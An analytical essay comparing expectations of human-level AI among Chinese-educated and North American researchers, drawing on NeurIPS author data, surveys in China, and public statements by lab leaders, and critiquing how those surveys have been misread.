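### Where do Chinese-educated researchers work?

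*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference and a second sample from 2022. The Economist applied the same method to almost 4,000 authors from the December 2025 conference.

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | Nearly half | About half |
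| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 37% | 58% | 68% |

Over six years, Chinese-educated authors went from mostly working abroad to mostly working in China. Most of this change seems to come from graduates who never leave China. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still in the United States and only ten had gone to China. Returning has become more common, though. According to The Economist, 12% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2019, and 28% had by 2025.

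Many researchers at China's leading labs have never worked abroad. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution studied the researchers who wrote seven papers for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 had worked only at Chinese institutions.

Researchers at American institutions are just as mixed. About 35% of the 2025 authors there had a first degree from China, and about as many had one from the United States, so a forecast from "researchers in the United States" would come from nearly equal numbers of the two groups.

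NeurIPS is an imperfect guide to the field. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in labs that publish little. If the Americans who no longer publish expect human-level AI especially soon, surveys that recruit conference authors will give a later date for North America than researchers there expect overall.

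### How could a survey separate upbringing from workplace?

A survey would need to record both. The regression could then be

ln(years) = *a* + *b* × (1 for an Asian first degree) + *c* × (1 for working in Asia)

The published regional gap combines two differences in forecasts. The first, *b*, is between Asian-educated researchers in North America and their North American-educated colleagues. The second, *c*, is between Asian-educated researchers who stayed in Asia and those who left. The gap equals *b* + *s* × *c*, where *s* is the share of the Asian-educated group that works in Asia.

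That share has risen, which could change the gap even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if people who stayed in Asia give timelines 1.5 times as long as those who left, and the share who stayed rises from 30% to 70%, the Asian group's typical timeline becomes 1.18 times as long as before (1.5 to the power of 0.4). A ratio of 1.6 between everyone else's timelines and Asia's would then fall to about 1.4. If the people who stayed expect human-level AI sooner than those who left, the gap would widen instead.

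Even this regression would not show how living in China affects a person's forecast, because people who emigrate may already have had different expectations. A better test would be to survey the same people before and after they move. But there were ten returns among 100 people in six years, so such a study would need a very large starting sample.

Nobody seems to have published timelines broken down by both where researchers took their first degree and where they work. The 2019 survey was too small for this comparison. With about 35 forecasters working in Asia and 60 who had left, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one group's timelines were at least 1.8 times as long as the other's. The 2023 survey would have the same chance of detecting a ratio of about 1.3 if a third of its 624 Asian-educated respondents worked in Asia. To make the comparison, the organisers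 would have to look up where each respondent was working at the time.

### What have surveys in China found?

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) surveyed 1,032 people in China between May and July 2021. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. The team shared an online questionnaire through the messaging app WeChat, so there is no response rate, and people interested in the subject were presumably more likely to answer. About 300 respondents were AI scholars or developers, and the rest worked in other sciences, the humanities or other professions.

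In this survey, "strong AI" covered both AGI, which Zeng and Sun defined as AI that can complete every task people can, and superintelligence, which surpasses people in every aspect of intelligence. Respondents were given a list of dates and chose when they expected strong AI to arrive. The most common choice was 2050, followed by "after 2120". More respondents thought strong AI would not arrive before 2050 than thought it would, so the median was 2050 or later.

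That isn't unusually early. In 2016, conference authors with first degrees from China forecast a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2044, and in 2019, authors from all regions forecast a 50% chance by 2060. The median in Zeng and Sun's survey could be close to either year or well after both, because they do not report how many people chose each date. Choosing a best guess from a list also differs from giving the year by which the probability reaches 50%, and people who are unsure may choose a round number such as 2050.

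Zeng and Sun concluded that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI somewhat later than scholars elsewhere. They compared their survey with Walsh's, in which AI experts gave a median of 2109 for a 90% chance of human-level AI. In their survey, 89% of respondents chose "after 2120" or an earlier date, which Zeng and Sun treated as later than Walsh's result.

The comparison doesn't work, because Walsh's 90% is a probability and the 89% is the share of respondents who picked any date at all. That share would be the same if 89% of respondents had chosen 2030 and the rest had answered "never".

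Other writers have made the error worse. Corvino and Li report that around 90% of Zeng and Sun's respondents thought strong AI would appear only after 2120. This cannot be right, since 2050 was the most common answer. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* cites the survey as evidence that most experts have negative attitudes towards developing large language models. But Zeng and Sun ran their survey more than a year before ChatGPT's release and asked about strong AI, which 77% of respondents thought people should develop.

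The answers show some scepticism, though. Just over 76% of the AI scholars and developers said strong AI was possible, yet about 88% chose a date for it. Unless many skipped the first question, some must have doubted that it was possible and picked a date anyway. Those who chose "after 2120" may have meant "never".

Zeng and Sun also asked roughly 60 holders of academic honours what level autonomous AI could reach by 2030, compared with various animals. Three people (5%) chose the human level, while 21% thought it would get no further than a fruit fly and 16% chose a rat.

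All these answers are more than five years old. Conference authors' timelines shortened sharply between 2022 and 2023, and people in China may have revised theirs too.

Of the students Corvino and Li polled in 2024, 50% agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans and 33% disagreed, but they gave no dates. In a similar poll of American adults, 67% considered this outcome at least moderately likely. The answer scales differ, so the 17-point difference is only a rough guide, but it doesn't support the idea that people in China are more likely to expect AI to surpass humans. Students at Tsinghua reported knowing more about AI than students at Peking University but were less likely to expect it to surpass humans.

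Interviews with AI researchers suggest the same. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that participants who knew the Chinese research community described widespread doubt there about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A professor from China said that Chinese companies were focused on applications: "They just want to use AI to make some money." The interviewers call their international comparisons speculative because they had little data. Someone can also doubt an intelligence explosion and still expect human-level AI soon.

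None of this evidence covers researchers in Japan, South Korea, India or Singapore, and there is no reason to assume that they agree with their colleagues in China. Even a small national survey can be useful if it shares its questions with other surveys. In 2013, 26 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence answered questions that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford also asked at international conferences. In AI Impacts' list of surveys, the Greek median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI is 2050, compared with 2048 and 2040 at two of those conferences. Survey organisers could do the same with the HLMI questions in several Asian countries.

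### What do prominent figures in China predict?

Company heads and leading researchers in China often talk about AGI but rarely say when they expect it. For example, Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and the founder of the AI company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), spoke about AGI at a summit in Beijing in January 2026. Tang described it as something that needs sustained effort: "It's very long-term, which makes it precisely worth investing in." ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* contains the translated transcript.

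At the same event, Tang was confident that a new paradigm (a new basic approach to building AI) would emerge during 2026. Tang said new model designs and continual learning might together offer "an opportunity to make machines just a little bit stronger than humans". Tang seems to think the remaining steps could come quickly, but these remarks don't give a date for AGI.

Tang's later statements are more ambitious. *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (TechNode, 2026) reports that Tang told employees about a research programme called "Touch High" in a July 2026 letter. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (Zimubang) analysed the letter in *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* ("The Chinese company most like Anthropic has to move 'three mountains'", 2026). The mountains are abilities that AI still lacks: carrying out long tasks, working in fully autonomous teams of agents, and improving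 itself. Zhipu plans to work on all three, and on safety, over two years.

*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November Tang was describing recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process of developing AI, as a critical path to AGI. A two-year plan to work on these problems doesn't mean Tang expects to solve them within two years.

Others are equally vague about timing. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, argued at the January summit that giving up on AGI would limit what human civilisation can achieve. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* reports that the DeepSeek engineer Gao Xi told a conference in November 2026 that "the opponent is not other model developers but the passing time". Gao spoke as though AGI would arrive, but gave no year.

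At the summit, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a 20% chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI in three to five years, and called that "already very optimistic". His estimate is about who will lead, not when HLMI will arrive. HLMI counts wherever it is built, so a researcher who expects American companies to stay ahead can still expect HLMI soon.

A summary from the Fudan Development Institute, a think tank at Fudan University in Shanghai, predicts that AI that can complete 90% of human tasks will emerge within two to three years. This is a much lower bar than HLMI. The summary also predicts that people and AI will be most valuable in combination.

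### How do North American leaders compare?

The heads of American companies have been more willing to put AGI close to the present. In early 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI described it as "coming into view", as Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reports. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* includes the view of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that AGI might come as soon as that year. Amodei's statement is about how early AGI could plausibly come, which is normally well before the year in which a forecaster's probability reaches 50%. (Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, who also make frequent predictions, work in London and so belong to neither group.)

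The 2016 order isn't visible among prominent figures. The earliest explicit dates come from the United States, and leaders in China mostly avoid giving dates. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because people who don't give dates may still expect AGI soon. Tang's plans and Gao's remark about time are at least compatible with expecting it within a few years.

The contrast may also reflect occupation more than country. Barfield contrasts Altman's optimism with the doubts of academics, and most respondents in the 2016 survey were academics. Comparing an American company head with a Chinese professor would confuse differences in occupation with differences between countries.

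### Do Chinese researchers think language models lead to AGI?

Some researchers working in China do not expect human-level AI sooner. The AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu argued in a January 2025 interview that China should not simply follow the American focus on large language models, which need enormous amounts of data and computing power. He wants China to pursue alternatives at the same time, including models of human cognition and methods that learn from little data (Yuan, 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*).

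Zhu's argument is about how to reach AGI and doesn't directly imply when it will arrive. Someone who thinks language models won't lead to AGI will expect it late if they think the alternatives are immature, but could expect it soon if they think one of them is about to succeed.

The speakers at the January summit had more confidence in larger models than Zhu did, but with reservations. Tang expected that making models bigger would continue to help, but at rising cost and with diminishing returns. Tang said that models still lacked, among other things, memory, continual learning and the integration of sight, sound and touch. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent, was more positive about existing methods, at least for business uses. Yao saw no sign of progress slowing there and thought that larger models and training on real tasks would keep adding value.

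Yao also said that researchers in China prefer problems that others have shown to be solvable, such as training a large model, and hesitate to work on long-term memory, where nobody knows whether an approach will succeed. Lin added that Alibaba's team needed most of its computing power just to serve customers, while American companies could devote far more to the next generation of research. These constraints could make someone pessimistic about China's chances of reaching AGI first without making them expect AGI to arrive later.

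Public doubts about large models are sometimes unrelated to AGI. In 2023, Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, called repeated development of foundation models a huge waste of resources. He argued that China needed many applications built on a few models. Baidu already had its own foundation model, so this position also suited its commercial interests.

### Is China pursuing AGI or applications?

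Western analysts disagree about China's priorities, and both sides sometimes treat those priorities as evidence of what Chinese researchers believe. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that the country's strategy serves long-term development goals, and that the idea of a race to AGI is misleading. *China's AI Strategy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, makes a similar case. It reports that most delegates at one of China's annual parliamentary sessions thought AGI was remote and had little relevance to the economy, whereas a year earlier some had called for a major national effort.

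Supporters of this view can point to the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. Gong Ke, a Chinese professor, told a panel in January 2026 that the plan is about getting AI widely adopted, not developing AGI. Digital Watch's *China’s AI+ Economy* (2026) gives the plan's targets as 70% use of AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* draws the opposite conclusion from the same plan. It argues that officials see AGI and applications as helping each other, and that the plan links the most advanced models to industrial modernisation, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, also think China is pursuing both. They agree that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but write that it has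 "by no means de-emphasized" general AI.

The companies' behaviour fits this second view better than a pure focus on applications. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Zhipu puts AGI ahead of quick profits, and Zimubang describes DeepSeek as also pursuing AGI. But after visiting an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues reported in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese labs treat AGI as one long-term goal among several.

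Graylin also found that the labs define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", without the godlike or conscious qualities some people associate with the term. A Chinese lab leader and an American one could therefore give the same date for AGI and still disagree about when HLMI will arrive.

We can't infer much about timelines from either reading. A government might promote applications because it thinks AGI is far away, or because applications bring growth now whatever happens later. It might fund AGI research because it expects success soon, or because it expects the work to take decades. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. It sensibly separates the question of whether policymakers are committed to AGI from the question of whether leading labs think it is imminent.

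### Why can't quotations replace a survey?

Company heads have reasons to sound confident. Two days before Tang's letter to employees about reaching AGI, Zhipu sold new shares worth HK$31.4 billion and planned to spend the proceeds by the end of 2027. Investors could also see from the letter what their money was for. American company heads raise money too, so they have the same incentive, but it doesn't necessarily lead to equally specific predictions in both countries.

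People may also weigh political consequences when they speak in public. Corvino and Li warn that respondents in China may give socially acceptable answers for fear of repercussions, even in an anonymous poll. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is less sensitive than an opinion about government regulation, but a well-known executive speaking under their own name has more reason to be careful than a student.

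Journalists choose which remarks to report, and a forecast of AGI next year makes a better headline than one for 2060. Survey respondents at least all get the same definition and give probabilities, and they include people whose forecasts journalists would not report.

Individual timelines overlap so much between regions that even a fair sample of a few researchers from each would be weak evidence about how the regions differ. It is therefore unsurprising to find an American researcher who expects AGI sooner than a Chinese researcher does.

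Many of these researchers are also hard to assign to one region. Yang earned an undergraduate degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, then returned to China to found Moonshot. The conference surveys would have put Yang in the Asian group the whole time, even during the doctorate. The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.
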